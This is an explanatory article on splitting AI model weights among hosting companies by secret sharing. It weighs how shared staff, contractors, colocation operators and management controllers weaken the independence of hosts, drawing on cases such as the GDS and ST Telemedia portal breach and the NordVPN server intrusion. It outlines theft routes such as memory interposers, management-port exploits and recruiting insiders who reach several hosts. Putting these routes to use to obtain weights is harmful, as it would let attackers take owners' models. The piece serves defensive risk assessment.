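# Shared staff, subcontractors and buildings among the hosts of secret-shared AI model weights

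## How model weights are split between hosts, and what independence requires

In secret-shared hosting, the owner of an AI model splits the model's weights into pieces and places each piece with a different hosting company, so that no single company can read the model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and producing them accounts for most of what the owner spent. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

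AI companies need more machines than they own, so they cannot protect model weights simply by keeping them on hardware they control. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe the usual compromise, in which the company rents accelerators in someone else's data centre and controls the software but not the physical hardware. A model in service then sits in the accelerators' memory for long periods. Encrypting the disks does not help much, because the chips need unencrypted numbers to calculate with. Hardware isolation ("confidential computing") reduces the exposure, but Jain and colleagues point out that it restricts access to the accelerator's memory without encrypting the contents, so someone who can probe the device may still recover the weights. An owner who distrusts the people around the machine therefore has a reason to want one that never holds the model.

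### Splitting a number

Secret sharing splits each weight into pieces, one for each host. In its simplest form, additive sharing, the pieces add up to the secret. Suppose a weight is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. The owner draws two random numbers in that range, say 17 and 80, and computes the third as 42 − 17 − 80 = −55, which is 45 modulo 100. Each host receives one number. The three numbers add up to 142, which is 42 modulo 100.

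If the first two hosts pool their shares, they get a sum of 97. If the missing share is 45, the secret is 42; if it is 46, the secret is 43, and so on through all hundred possibilities. Each possible secret is as likely as it was before the hosts pooled their shares. The same holds for the other two pairs. More computing power would not help, because two shares contain no information about the secret.

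A real system repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers for every weight and uses a much larger modulus, commonly 2<sup>64</sup>. Weights are fractions, so the owner first turns them into integers. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses the standard encoding, which multiplies each weight by a power of two and rounds the result. With 12 fractional bits, 0.3125 becomes 1,280. Each secret share on its own is random noise, so a host can't read any of the weights from its share. In ordinary distributed serving, one machine holds the first layers of a model and another holds the rest, so each operator can read its part.

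Additive sharing needs every share, so one lost server makes the set useless. Adi Shamir's scheme of 1979 lets the owner choose a threshold instead: any *k* of the *n* shares rebuild the secret, and *k* − 1 reveal nothing. The owner makes the secret *s* the constant term of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random,

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p,$$

where *p* is a prime larger than any possible secret, and gives host number *i* the value *f*(*i*). For *k* = 2 the polynomial is a straight line. Two points fix a line, while a single point lies on lines that start at every possible height. With *s* = 42, *a*<sub>1</sub> = 17 and *p* = 101, the first three hosts get 59, 76 and 93, and the first two can recover the secret as 2 × 59 − 76 = 42.

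Replicated sharing lowers the threshold to two by giving each piece to more than one host. With the additive pieces 17, 80 and 45 from the earlier example, the first host gets 17 and 80, the second gets 80 and 45, and the third gets 45 and 17. Each host lacks one piece, but any two hosts together have all three. *PUMA* (2023), an early system for running language models on shares, uses this scheme. *Panther* (2025), a framework for graph neural networks in the cloud, has a four-party version in which any two parties suffice. The lower threshold also makes theft easier, because a thief in the three-company example has to reach only two companies instead of all three.

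### Computing without reassembling

Multi-party computation (MPC) lets the hosts answer a query without putting the weights back together, which would defeat most of the purpose of splitting them. To add two shared numbers, each host adds the pieces it holds, and the results are valid shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder because the product includes terms whose factors sit on different hosts. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the hosts must therefore exchange data for each multiplication before they can use the result. Replicated sharing makes the local part easier, since for every pair of pieces at least one host holds both factors, but the hosts still have to exchange data to get the product back into the replicated form.

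In *PUMA*, the model owner and the user each send shares to three computing parties. Every layer of the model takes shares as input and outputs shares, so the weights stay split from loading to the final answer, which only the user reassembles.

For a model with a trillion weights, a share in 64-bit arithmetic takes up about 8 terabytes per host, compared with 2 terabytes for the whole model in the 16-bit format common for ordinary serving. Under replicated sharing, each host holds two pieces and stores 16 terabytes. The shares consist of random numbers, so they can't be compressed. RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes leaving over a network are easier to notice. Sharing adds to this advantage by multiplying the amount a thief has to move. The advantage is weaker against someone who works in the building, because a single large hard disk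 can hold 8 terabytes.

### How far MPC inference has come

*PUMA* ran LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, at about five minutes per token. *Comet* (2025) reports similar speeds for two models of about that size, which took more than 60 minutes to produce 16 tokens from a 512-token input over a 5-gigabit connection. Communication took over 90% of that time. Ma and colleagues report much shorter times. On two GPUs, one per party, their system takes 5.6 to 8.9 seconds for a run of LLaMA-7B and 6.2 to 10.6 seconds for LLaMA-3.1-8B, on inputs of 16 to 64 tokens. Each run also uses 69 to 160 gigabytes of key material, which the hosts cannot reuse.

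The times in minutes and seconds are for different tasks. Ma and colleagues hide the user's prompt but treat the model's weights as public unless stated otherwise. Their method also works with secret-shared weights, but the published times do not show how long that would take. Such mismatches are common. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable, because the rest differed in factors such as the workload, the assets they protected or the overheads they counted.

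The same review reports that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights, while production models exceed a trillion. For a 70-billion-weight model, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours of computing per token, plus terabytes of communication for one-time setup. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, examined eight cryptographic inference protocols. Two had results for models with 7 billion weights or more, and no developers had evaluated their protocol on a production service. No AI company has publicly said that it serves a frontier model from secret shares, and on these figures one probably could not do so at a usable speed today.

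MOSAIC, which *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) compares with its own system, comes close to this at a larger scale. It hides both the user's input and the weights of a 72-billion-weight model from the GPUs that do most of the arithmetic. But MOSAIC needs a trusted GPU to direct the work, which takes that GPU 43 milliseconds per token. The owner therefore still has to trust one machine and the people around it, a need that secret sharing between hosts is supposed to remove. Storing a model in shares without running it needs none of this computation and is feasible now, though the owner has to rebuild the weights somewhere before using them.

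Communication time also affects how separate the hosts can be, because an owner who wants speed will favour a few hosts placed close together. Liu and colleagues rewrote a widely used MPC framework for a fast local network and made a secret-sharing workload about ten times faster. They estimate, in what they describe as an optimistic projection, that moving from wide-area links to such networks could eventually bring a gain of up to a factor of 1,000. They propose putting the parties in neighbouring data centres, or even in one rented building. Adding hosts to raise the threshold can also slow computation. In the experiments in *Federated Inference* (2026), latency on small networks rose with the number of parties even with no network delay between them.

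### What the non-collusion assumption says

All of these schemes rest on a non-collusion assumption, and the name is misleading. It suggests that the danger is a deal between companies. What the mathematics requires is broader. For any adversary *a*, let *H*(*a*) be the set of hosts whose shares *a* can obtain by any route. The assumption is that

$$|H(a)| \le k-1 \quad \text{for every } a,$$

where *a* may be a person, a company, a state or a group that cooperates. Agreement between the hosts does not appear in the condition. If one intruder breaks into two hosts of a 2-of-3 scheme, the intruder has the model, even if the two companies are bitter rivals and every manager at both is honest. Nor do the two thefts have to happen on the same day, unless the owner has refreshed the shares in between.

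Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova formalize this distinction in *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation*. Standard security proofs use a single "monolithic" adversary that controls all the corrupted parties and sees everything they see. They add independent adversaries, each of which corrupts at most one party, sees only what that party sees and shares no state with the others. They suggest that adversaries might be independent in practice because collusion is infeasible or too costly, or because physical barriers, the law or conflicting interests prevent it. Separate attackers may also lack the means to compromise the same system.

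Most of the reasons on that list concern what the parties would choose to do. Liu and colleagues similarly expect large cloud companies to stay honest, because the damage to their reputation would probably outweigh the value of the stolen data. This seems right about corporate decisions, but it offers little assurance about a technician with badges for two sites, who needs no one's agreement and isn't responsible for protecting the employer's reputation. Only the last reason on the list is relevant to that case, and whether it holds depends on who has access to what.

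Das and colleagues note that most systems assume a "semi-honest" adversary, one that follows the protocol and tries to learn from what it sees. An insider who alters a host's software breaks that assumption, and the protocol's guarantee may then fail with fewer than *k* hosts compromised. Some fast protocols also rely on an extra party. Ma and colleagues, for example, assume that a separate source supplies the random masks and keys the hosts use. In a version with secret-shared weights, someone who knew the masks and could also watch one host could subtract them and read what they cover, so the owner would have to count the supplier of the masks along with the hosts when assessing independence.

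### A host is a stack of organisations

Whether the condition holds depends on what counts as a host, which could be anything from the company named on the contract down to an individual person. That company may run its own servers or buy capacity from another operator. Someone else may own the building, outside firms maintain the equipment, and agencies may supply some of the staff. The table shows three invented hosts in a 2-of-3 scheme.

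| Layer | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand on the contract | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Server operator | Alder | Birch | Birch, selling capacity to Cedar |
| Building owner | Northgate | Northgate | Harbour Park |
| Maintenance firm | Fenwick | Ortolan | Fenwick |
| Staffing agency | Tallis | Tallis | Tallis |
| Night technician | R. Moss | J. Lane | R. Moss |

The three hosts are independent according to the contracts, but every other row of the table contains an overlap. In a 2-of-3 scheme, an overlap between two hosts can expose the weights, because any two shares are enough to reconstruct them. Some overlaps are more dangerous than others. Birch administers the servers behind two shares and may be able to read both directly. Northgate has no login on any of the machines but can physically reach the hardware of two hosts. Tallis does not handle the machines itself,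 but it decides whom to send.

Liu and colleagues treat two of these overlaps as failures or near-failures of distributed trust. If both parties run in one cloud data centre, they say, a malicious employee of the cloud company could see both parties' memory. If the parties bring their own servers to a rented building, the building operator has physical access to both sets and could tamper with them, such as by installing a device that reads data on its way to memory. They recommend that well-resourced parties use separate buildings with no employees in common, for either administration or physical security. Requirements in practice are often looser. Researchers commonly ask for different cloud companies, but some deployments use different regions of the same company's cloud, which leaves that company in overall control of both parties' systems.

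Some overlap remains even under the strict version. Liu and colleagues accept that their separate data centres would still share hardware vendors and supply chains, and that neighbouring sites may fall under the same government. An owner can see those dependencies from outside. The ones in the lower rows of the table are harder to see, because they need not appear in the owner's own contracts. Cedar's purchase from Birch would appear in an agreement between those two companies, and R. Moss's two jobs might appear only in the agency's shift schedule.

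## How one person's access to several hosts weakens a secret-sharing scheme

R. Moss's two jobs endanger the weights only if they give Moss access to two shares. Holding administrator passwords at both sites would do that, but changing the air filters at both would not. The owner therefore has to work out what someone with each kind of access could extract from a machine before counting the links between hosts.

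### Which kinds of access reach a share

The table goes roughly from the least direct route to the most direct.

| Access | Route to the share | Possible obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the room | None without touching a machine | Locked racks, cameras, escorts |
| Handling the hardware | Removing a disk, or fitting a device that reads memory | Disk encryption and, in part, memory encryption |
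| Using the out-of-band management port | Controlling the server from beneath its operating system | Separate management network, strong credentials |
| Administering the operating system | Reading the share from memory or disk | Confidential computing, if the host uses it |
| Pushing software | Adding code that copies the share during normal work | Code review, signatures, limits on outgoing traffic |

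Someone who takes a disk out of a server can read the share if the host stored it unencrypted, and otherwise also needs the key. Reading the share from memory takes more skill, but can still be practical. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack on the latest confidential-computing protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker places a small piece of hardware between one memory chip and its slot on the motherboard, and must also compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes. Intel (2025) responded that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type.

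Secret sharing weakens one part of this attack. Intel describes the underlying method as building a dictionary that translates encrypted memory back into plain values, which works for data with few possible values. Random shares almost never repeat, so a dictionary should be of little use against them. The attack probably does more harm by undermining attestation, the signed proof that a server is running the code its customer wanted. Schneier concludes that nobody can trust the protections on a machine after the attack. An owner who releases shares only to servers that pass attestation might therefore send one to the attacker.

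The management port is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the server's normal work. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. It keeps working when the server is shut down. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that attackers can use these controllers to switch off security features, alter data on attached disks and spread malicious code across a network. InfoQ (2026) reported that reinstalling the operating system may not remove an intruder, because the controller runs at a lower level.

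Many of these controllers are also badly protected. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre management firmware, for which the company's security researchers built nine working exploits. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 36,000 controllers on the open internet with a 13-year-old flaw. A contractor who maintains only the management network at two hosts should therefore count as having access to both shares.

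Unless hardware isolation prevents it, an operating-system administrator can read the share from memory without any exploit. People who push software to the host don't need a login, because their code runs where the share is. Their access is also the most likely kind to span hosts, because companies that compute together have to run compatible versions of the same protocol and may well get them from the same supplier.

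### The minimum insider set

Once the owner has decided which access counts, the rest fits in a table with a row for each insider and a column for each host. A mark means that the insider can obtain that host's share. Let *R*(*i*) be the set of hosts marked in the row of insider *i*. The minimum insider set is the smallest group *S* whose rows together cover at least *k* hosts, and its size is

$$m = \min\Big\{\,|S| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{i \in S} R(i)\Big| \ge k \Big\}.$$

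The non-collusion assumption fails as soon as one adversary controls a group of people who together have access to *k* shares, the number needed to reconstruct the weights. Let *m* be the number of people in the smallest such group. If one person has access to several hosts, *m* can be smaller than *k*, so an owner who has chosen a threshold of three may wrongly assume that *m* is also three.

Suppose there are five hosts, A to E, and any three shares rebuild the weights. Each host has its own administrator. A technician also works at both A and B, and a self-employed contractor works at both C and D.

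| Insider | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's administrator | ✓ | | | | |
| B's administrator | | ✓ | | | |
| C's administrator | | | ✓ | | |
| D's administrator | | | | ✓ | |
| E's administrator | | | | | ✓ |
| Technician | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Contractor | | | ✓ | ✓ | |

With only the five administrators, an attacker has to recruit three people. Adding either the technician or the contractor reduces that to two. The technician needs only one partner from C, D or E, which makes three possible pairs. Adding the contractor as well raises the number of pairs that work to seven, including the technician and contractor together, who reach four hosts between them. The attacker then has more people to try and can still succeed after more refusals.

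Now suppose the contractor also wins the contract for A. That one person can then reach A, C and D, so the minimum drops to one. The threshold is still three and the cryptography works as before. Company A has only changed a supplier, perhaps without knowing who else the supplier works for.

The table can make the scheme look safer than it is, because it treats each person's access separately. TEE.fail requires someone to handle the hardware and someone to compromise the kernel. A technician who can open the servers at three hosts and a support engineer who can alter the kernel at the same three might each have an empty row because neither can reach a share alone, yet together they could reach all three. The owner can add a row for the pair and count it as two people. The scheme can also be safer than the table suggests, because an attacker must recruit at least two people to get the share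 from a host where nobody can reach it alone.

Finding the smallest group is a version of the set-cover problem. No known method solves every large case quickly, but cases with only a few hosts are easy. With five hosts, the table can have at most 31 different non-empty rows. People with identical rows are interchangeable, so the owner needs to consider only one copy of each row, however many people work there. For a threshold of three, the owner first looks for a single row with at least three marks, then checks at most 465 pairs of different rows for one that covers three hosts. If neither search succeeds, the smallest group has three people, provided that at least three hosts have someone who can reach the share. Filling in the table from real contracts and shift schedules is much harder than doing this search.

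### What a shared insider does to the odds

The minimum insider set doesn't measure how likely a compromise is. Suppose the owner uses three hosts and the attacker needs all three shares. Over some period, the attacker has a probability *p* = 0.02 of compromising each host, independently of the others. The chance of getting all three shares is 0.02³ = 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000.

Next, add one insider who reaches all three hosts and whom the attacker compromises with probability *q* = 0.005. The attacker succeeds either through that person or by breaking into the hosts one at a time:

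$$P = q + (1-q)\,p^3 = 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.000008 \approx 0.005.$$

The risk is now about 1 in 200, some 600 times higher. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The shared person doesn't have to be unusually corruptible for this to happen. In this example they are only a quarter as likely to be compromised as any single host, yet they account for more than 99% of the risk.

Adding hosts looks like the obvious remedy. It does nothing useful if the same person reaches the new ones too.

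| Hosts, all necessary | Risk without a shared insider | Risk with an insider who reaches all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.005008 |
| 4 | 0.00000016 | 0.00500016 |
| 5 | 0.0000000032 | 0.0050000032 |

Each extra host divides the risk in the middle column by 50, but the risk in the last column never falls below *q*. A fourth host outside the insider's reach would cut that risk by a factor of 50, to about 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, because the attacker would then need both the insider and a separate break-in.

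Partial overlap matters as well. If the owner requires *k* hosts and the shared insider reaches *r* of them, the risk is roughly

$$P \approx q\,p^{\,k-r} + p^{\,k}.$$

With three hosts and an insider who has access to two of them, this comes to about 0.000108, or 13 times the risk without that person. Adding hosts without raising the threshold also increases the risk, even if the hosts share no staff, because the attacker can choose among more combinations of hosts. With independent hosts, a 3-of-5 scheme has a risk of about 0.000078, ten times that of a 3-of-3 scheme.

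### Common-cause failure

Safety engineers have studied the same problem since the 1970s. They install several sensors or valves so that one can fail without causing a disaster, and then look for anything that could make them all fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, which makes a component fail, from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to the same cause but does not trigger a failure by itself. Their examples of coupling factors include shared hardware, software, procedures, location, and maintenance and operational staff. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of one operator who calibrates every level transmitter on a vessel. The technician who works at A and B is a coupling factor, and successfully recruiting them would be the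 root cause.

The most common way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides the failure rate λ of each component, or "channel", into an independent part and a common part:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda.$$

Here β is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a common cause. The model treats every such failure as taking out all the channels at once. For equipment that engineers test at intervals of length τ, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that the system won't work when someone needs it. With two channels, either of which is enough, it is approximately

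$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2},$$

and with three channels, of which two have to work,

$$[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2 + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

Both systems fail when two channels fail, so they correspond to 2-of-2 and 2-of-3 secret sharing. Only the independent terms differ. With λτ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the independent term is 0.000108 for 2-of-2 and 0.000324 for 2-of-3, while the common-cause term is 0.001 for both. The common-cause term is larger even though nine out of ten failures are independent.

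In the three-host example above, β would be about 0.2, since the shared insider accounts for 0.005 of the roughly 0.025 probability that a given host is compromised. β is sometimes about this high in real equipment. SINTEF reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from Norwegian petroleum facilities. Among 346 level transmitters, it found 54 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, 13 of which belonged to three common-cause events. That gives a β between 0.13 and 0.24, depending on how one counts the larger events.

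Engineers without such data use checklists, which give modest credit for separate maintenance crews. The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) awards 2.5 points if different people maintain each channel at different times. A logic system gets 7 points if its channels use different electrical technologies, and thorough environmental testing is worth 20. The total determines β, which is 2% for a logic system with 45 to 70 points. A logic system with 60 points therefore gets the same β whether or not one crew maintains every channel.

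Little can be concluded from those weights, because IEC had no data on common-cause hardware failures to calibrate them and says they rest on engineering judgement. SINTEF's reviews suggest that the checklist's upper limit of 10% for sensors and valves is too low at some facilities. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, object that the standard's 2010 edition still gives no basis for its scores. Their longer checklist has separate questions on whether different people maintain each channel and whether maintenance is fully independent.

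### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

An accident that almost killed 172 people shows why those two questions differ. On 5 May 1983, a Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for Nassau and lost oil from all three engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the leaks to a routine job the night before. Mechanics had replaced a magnetic detector that catches metal particles in each engine's oil system. Each detector needed two rubber O-rings to seal it, but none of the three had any.

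The crew shut down the first engine when its oil pressure fell and turned back to Miami. Then the gauges for all three engines dropped to zero. The captain assumed the instruments were faulty, since he put the chance of all three engines running out of oil at "one in millions I would think". He was multiplying small probabilities as if the engines would fail independently. The other two engines stopped, and the aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first one and landed.

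Two mechanics made this mistake, one on engines 1 and 3 and the other on engine 2. They normally collected detectors with the O-rings already fitted from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three from the stock room, in sealed packages tagged as serviceable. Both men assumed that the O-rings were in place. They then turned each engine over for about ten seconds, saw no leak and finished the job.

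Requiring a different mechanic for each engine would not have saved the flight, because three mechanics using detectors from that stock room could have made the same mistake. The engines depended on the same source of parts and the same maintenance habit. Hosts can have a similar weakness if they share no employees but use the same firm to prepare their servers.

The airline had already had 12 incidents with these detectors or their seals in under two years, according to the NTSB. It disciplined mechanics, and after the later incidents the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also blamed individual mechanics instead of the procedure. After Flight 855, the airline began supplying the O-rings in a separate package, so that a mechanic would have to fit them, and required a leak test of at least 30 seconds.

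The FAA rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*, published in the Federal Register in 2007, later restricted such work on aircraft that fly long routes far from an alternate airport. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline may not service the same or substantially similar critical systems during one maintenance visit if a mistake could make them fail. If it cannot avoid doing so, it must use a different technician for each system or have a second qualified person supervise. The rule was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes US regulations. Servicing the engines on separate visits is the stronger measure, because a bad batch of parts can then be discovered on one engine before the other is serviced. Using a different technician for each engine would not have caught the missing O-rings.

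### Where the comparison breaks down

The missing seals on that aircraft were an accident, but a recruiter who wants the weights will deliberately look for the person with the most marks in the table. Suppose 50 people work at the three hosts, one of them reaches all three, and each would accept an approach with a probability of 5%. An attacker who approached one of the 50 at random would get all three shares with a probability of 0.001. An attacker who knew whom to approach would succeed with a probability of 0.05. These figures are also invented, but they show why the owner cannot estimate *q* from the honesty of an average employee. *q* also depends on what the attacker knows and offers, and on whether the person reports the approach.

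Attackers also adapt, unlike mechanical faults. Fixing the seals on one aircraft engine doesn't make another engine leak, but if the owner takes the shared technician off one site, a recruiter can approach the contractor instead. Beta, as engineers estimate it from past failures or a checklist, doesn't account for this. The minimum insider set accounts for it better because it describes the best option of an attacker who knows everyone's access. However, it probably overstates what most attackers know, and it treats an underpaid night technician and a loyal senior engineer as equally easy to recruit.

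Spacing out the work helps a lot with aircraft but does little against theft. An oil leak shows up on the next flight, whereas a host keeps answering queries as usual after someone copies its share. A gap between visits therefore helps only if the owner refreshes the shares in the meantime. The risk is also hard to measure. SINTEF could count failed transmitters because someone tested them, but no routine test of a server reveals whether someone has copied its share.

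The comparison holds up better for honest mistakes. If a technician sets the same weak password on the management controllers at two hosts, an outsider who discovers it at one host can try it at the other without recruiting the technician. Engineers would ordinarily call this a common-cause failure.

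## Colocation buildings and remote-hands technicians

A colocation operator rents out space, power, cooling and network connections in a data centre to customers who install their own servers. Two hosts with different owners, staff and software can therefore keep their machines a few metres apart, behind doors that one company controls. Liu and colleagues list Equinix, Digital Realty, Hurricane Electric and Rackspace among the companies that offer colocation. A cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the layer of software underneath every customer's virtual machines, but a colocation operator has no such layer because customers run whatever they like on their own hardware.

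### From the front door to the server

Small customers rent a rack or part of one, while larger customers rent a private room or a cage, a section of the floor behind metal mesh. Visitors usually pass a reception desk and one or more badge-controlled doors before they reach the lock on the cage. The customer decides who may visit, but the operator issues the badges, runs the system that checks them and watches most of the cameras. If two customers want a fast link, the operator can run a cable, called a cross-connect, directly between their servers.

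Hosts rarely keep their own engineers in such a building around the clock. If a disk fails at night, an engineer at the host opens a remote-hands ticket in the operator's customer portal, naming the rack, the server and the job. The operator checks, sometimes by phone, that the request came from someone on the customer's contact list. A technician then opens the cage, finds the server by its label, swaps the disk and closes the ticket, perhaps with a photograph. Other common jobs include restarting a frozen machine, moving a cable, and connecting a keyboard and screen so that the engineer can give instructions over the phone.

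The engineer learns what happened mainly from the technician. A ticket that records a new disk in slot 4 doesn't reveal whether the technician also plugged something into the server above it. Contracts vary, but control usually divides like this:

| Item | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Outer doors, badges and visitor list | Operator, on the customer's instructions |
| Cameras in corridors and aisles | Operator |
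| Power, cooling and cables between customers | Operator |
| Lock on the cage | Customer or operator; the operator often keeps an emergency key |
| Server hardware | Customer, except during a remote-hands job |
| Management port | Customer, unless someone at the server resets it |
| Operating system, software and encryption keys | Customer |

If two hosts share a building, a night technician there may need to be marked under both in the owner's table of insiders. Disk encryption protects against the easiest theft, in which the technician reports a working disk as faulty and takes it home.

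### How much of a cloud sits in rented buildings

Cloud companies also rent colocation space, so even a well-known host may not control the building its servers are in. The best evidence comes from leaked Amazon documents that journalists described in November 2025. According to SourceMaterial's *Amazon's hidden data centres* (2025), Amazon used 924 data centres in 2023. TTNews' *Amazon Data Center Count Surges Past 900 Sites*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the same leak, adds that Amazon relied on more than 440 colocation sites in early 2024. Colocation supplied about a fifth of its computing power. Amazon had at least 180 colocation partners, including Equinix, the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, and Markley, which runs a data centre in Boston. In some buildings Amazon had only a few racks in a dedicated room, while in Frankfurt and Tokyo it filled most or all of some enormous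 buildings.

Amazon replied that "we own and operate the majority of our data centers" and that it uses other companies' sites where they add capacity or geographic reach. Its claim to own the majority fits its computing power better than its number of buildings. Colocation sites alone make up nearly half of the buildings, and Amazon also rented more than 220 "edge" locations, which connect customers near large cities to its network. Counting those, Amazon rented roughly 70% of its sites. An owner of model weights can't easily find out which kind of building a secret share would be in, because Amazon keeps the locations secret and its agreements with landlords are generally private.

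Rival clouds probably use the same buildings in some places, though the public evidence is indirect. TTNews reports that colocation operators typically divide a building among several clients. Many of the edge locations are inside telecommunications hubs run by other companies, and some exist partly to take in traffic from other cloud providers, which suggests that those providers have equipment there or nearby. That equipment may be only for networking, with no servers that could hold a share. The evidence for shared operators is clearer. A Bloomberg story carried by The Columbian, about stolen logins at two Asian colocation companies, lists Alibaba, Amazon, Huawei and Microsoft among the customers. Any two of them may have used different buildings, but customers of one operator can still depend on the same portal, badge system and technicians.

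For a rough sense of the odds, suppose each of three hosts has a fifth of its computing power in colocation, as Amazon did, and places its share at random. The chance that at least two of the three shares end up in colocation is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104,$$

or about 10%. The chance that those two also have the same operator is lower. For large AI models it may be lower again, since SourceMaterial contrasts the typical colocation site, which is small and urban, with complexes such as Amazon's Project Rainier in rural Indiana. But this calculation assumes that the hosts choose their sites independently. Hosts that compute on shares together have a reason to choose a site jointly, and a building with cross-connects is an obvious candidate.

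### Stolen logins at GDS and ST Telemedia

A thief who can open remote-hands tickets may not need to recruit a technician. Between 2021 and 2023, hackers obtained logins for the customer-support websites of two large operators, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres of Singapore. Resecurity, the security firm that found the logins, described the campaign in *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* (2023) without naming the two operators, but Bloomberg identified them.

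Resecurity believes, with moderate confidence, that the hackers took more than 2,000 records from the Chinese operator. These seem to have included passwords, email addresses, phone numbers and references to identity cards that the operator probably used to verify its customers. The hackers also got a list of the cameras in the data centres and broke into an internal email account that staff used to register visitors. They took a database of about 1,210 customer records from the Singaporean operator. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reports that the hacks affected around 2,000 customers in total and that the camera list had some 30,000 entries, many with passwords such as "admin". The hackers logged in to the accounts of at least five customers, including China's main foreign-exchange and debt trading platform.

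Resecurity found that the hackers had also looked into whether remote hands was available, and in January 2023 it found signs of attempts to enter the portal accounts of ten more organisations. Those portals let customers request remote hands, grant people access and move equipment in or out. SC Media's *Two data centers used by major tech firms hacked* (2023) reports attempts on server-management systems such as iDRAC, Dell's version of the management controller. But Resecurity only lists these systems among the probable targets and doesn't describe a break-in to any of them. No one has reported that the hackers managed to send a technician to a server.

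Both operators denied that their customers' systems or data were at risk. GDS told Bloomberg that the website handled only non-critical functions, such as tickets, equipment deliveries and maintenance reports, and that staff typically confirmed requests offline. ST Telemedia described its system as a ticketing tool with no connection to critical data infrastructure, and it found no unauthorised access. Among the customers, Tencent said that operators cannot access the data on its servers, and Wells Fargo said that GDS had no access to its data, systems or network.

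The denials are believable for computer networks, since a login for a support website doesn't open a customer's server. But the functions that GDS called non-critical bring people and parts to the server, so security depends heavily on the offline confirmation. Calling a number that the operator already has on file would stop most impostors, but checking an identity-card reference would be much weaker if hackers had already stolen those references.

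Resecurity sent its first warning about the theft in September 2021, but GDS did not force all users to change their passwords until January 2023. GDS's explanation was that one customer had never reset a former employee's password.

One portal holds the accounts of many customers, so if two hosts of secret-shared weights use the same operator, a single breach could expose both accounts even though no person works for both hosts. An operator can also depend on other operators. The third victim in Resecurity's account was a US data-centre company that was a customer of one of the Asian operators, and the hackers obtained its staff's logins for that operator's portal.

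### The NordVPN server in Finland

In March 2018 an intruder got into a server in Helsinki through a management controller. NordVPN, which sells encrypted internet connections, rented the server from the hosting company Creanova. NordVPN (2019) blames a remote-management account that the data centre had added without telling it. The data centre deleted the account on 20 March 2018, again without telling NordVPN, which learned of the break-in on 13 April 2019.

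Creanova disputes this. It told Data Center Dynamics that its staff never create additional accounts, that the intruder had created the ones in question, and that NordVPN knew about the management system but never asked Creanova to close the port. Creanova's terms also made any customer with sole administrator rights responsible for the server's security. The published evidence doesn't show who was right. Either way, an intruder could get in through the management system, beneath the operating system, and each company considered the other responsible for securing it.

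NordVPN confirmed in Infosecurity Magazine's *VPN Hacks Highlight Extended Security Challenge* that the intruder gained full administrator access. The intruder also took an encryption key. Someone with that access could have copied a share from an ordinary server's memory. During the delay of almost 13 months, an owner who didn't know about the theft would have had no special reason to refresh the shares. An owner who refreshed them on a fixed schedule would not have to depend on the hosting company to disclose a theft.

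Keys from two of NordVPN's competitors, TorGuard and VikingVPN, appeared in the same leak. TorGuard's chief executive, Benjamin Van Pelt, told Infosecurity Magazine that the evidence seemed to point to a single hosting reseller, which had worked with all three companies and resold servers from every data centre involved. He suspected someone with close access to the reseller's internal system. If he was right, one supplier connected three rivals that had no wish to cooperate. However, this is only one account, and it conflicts with Creanova's description of an outside hacker.

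NordVPN rented this server, whereas a colocation customer brings its own and can set up the management controller before delivery. NordVPN wrote in 2020 that it was moving to colocated servers. Colocation improves security for many hosts because it removes the hosting company's accounts from the machine, although the building operator still has physical access to it.

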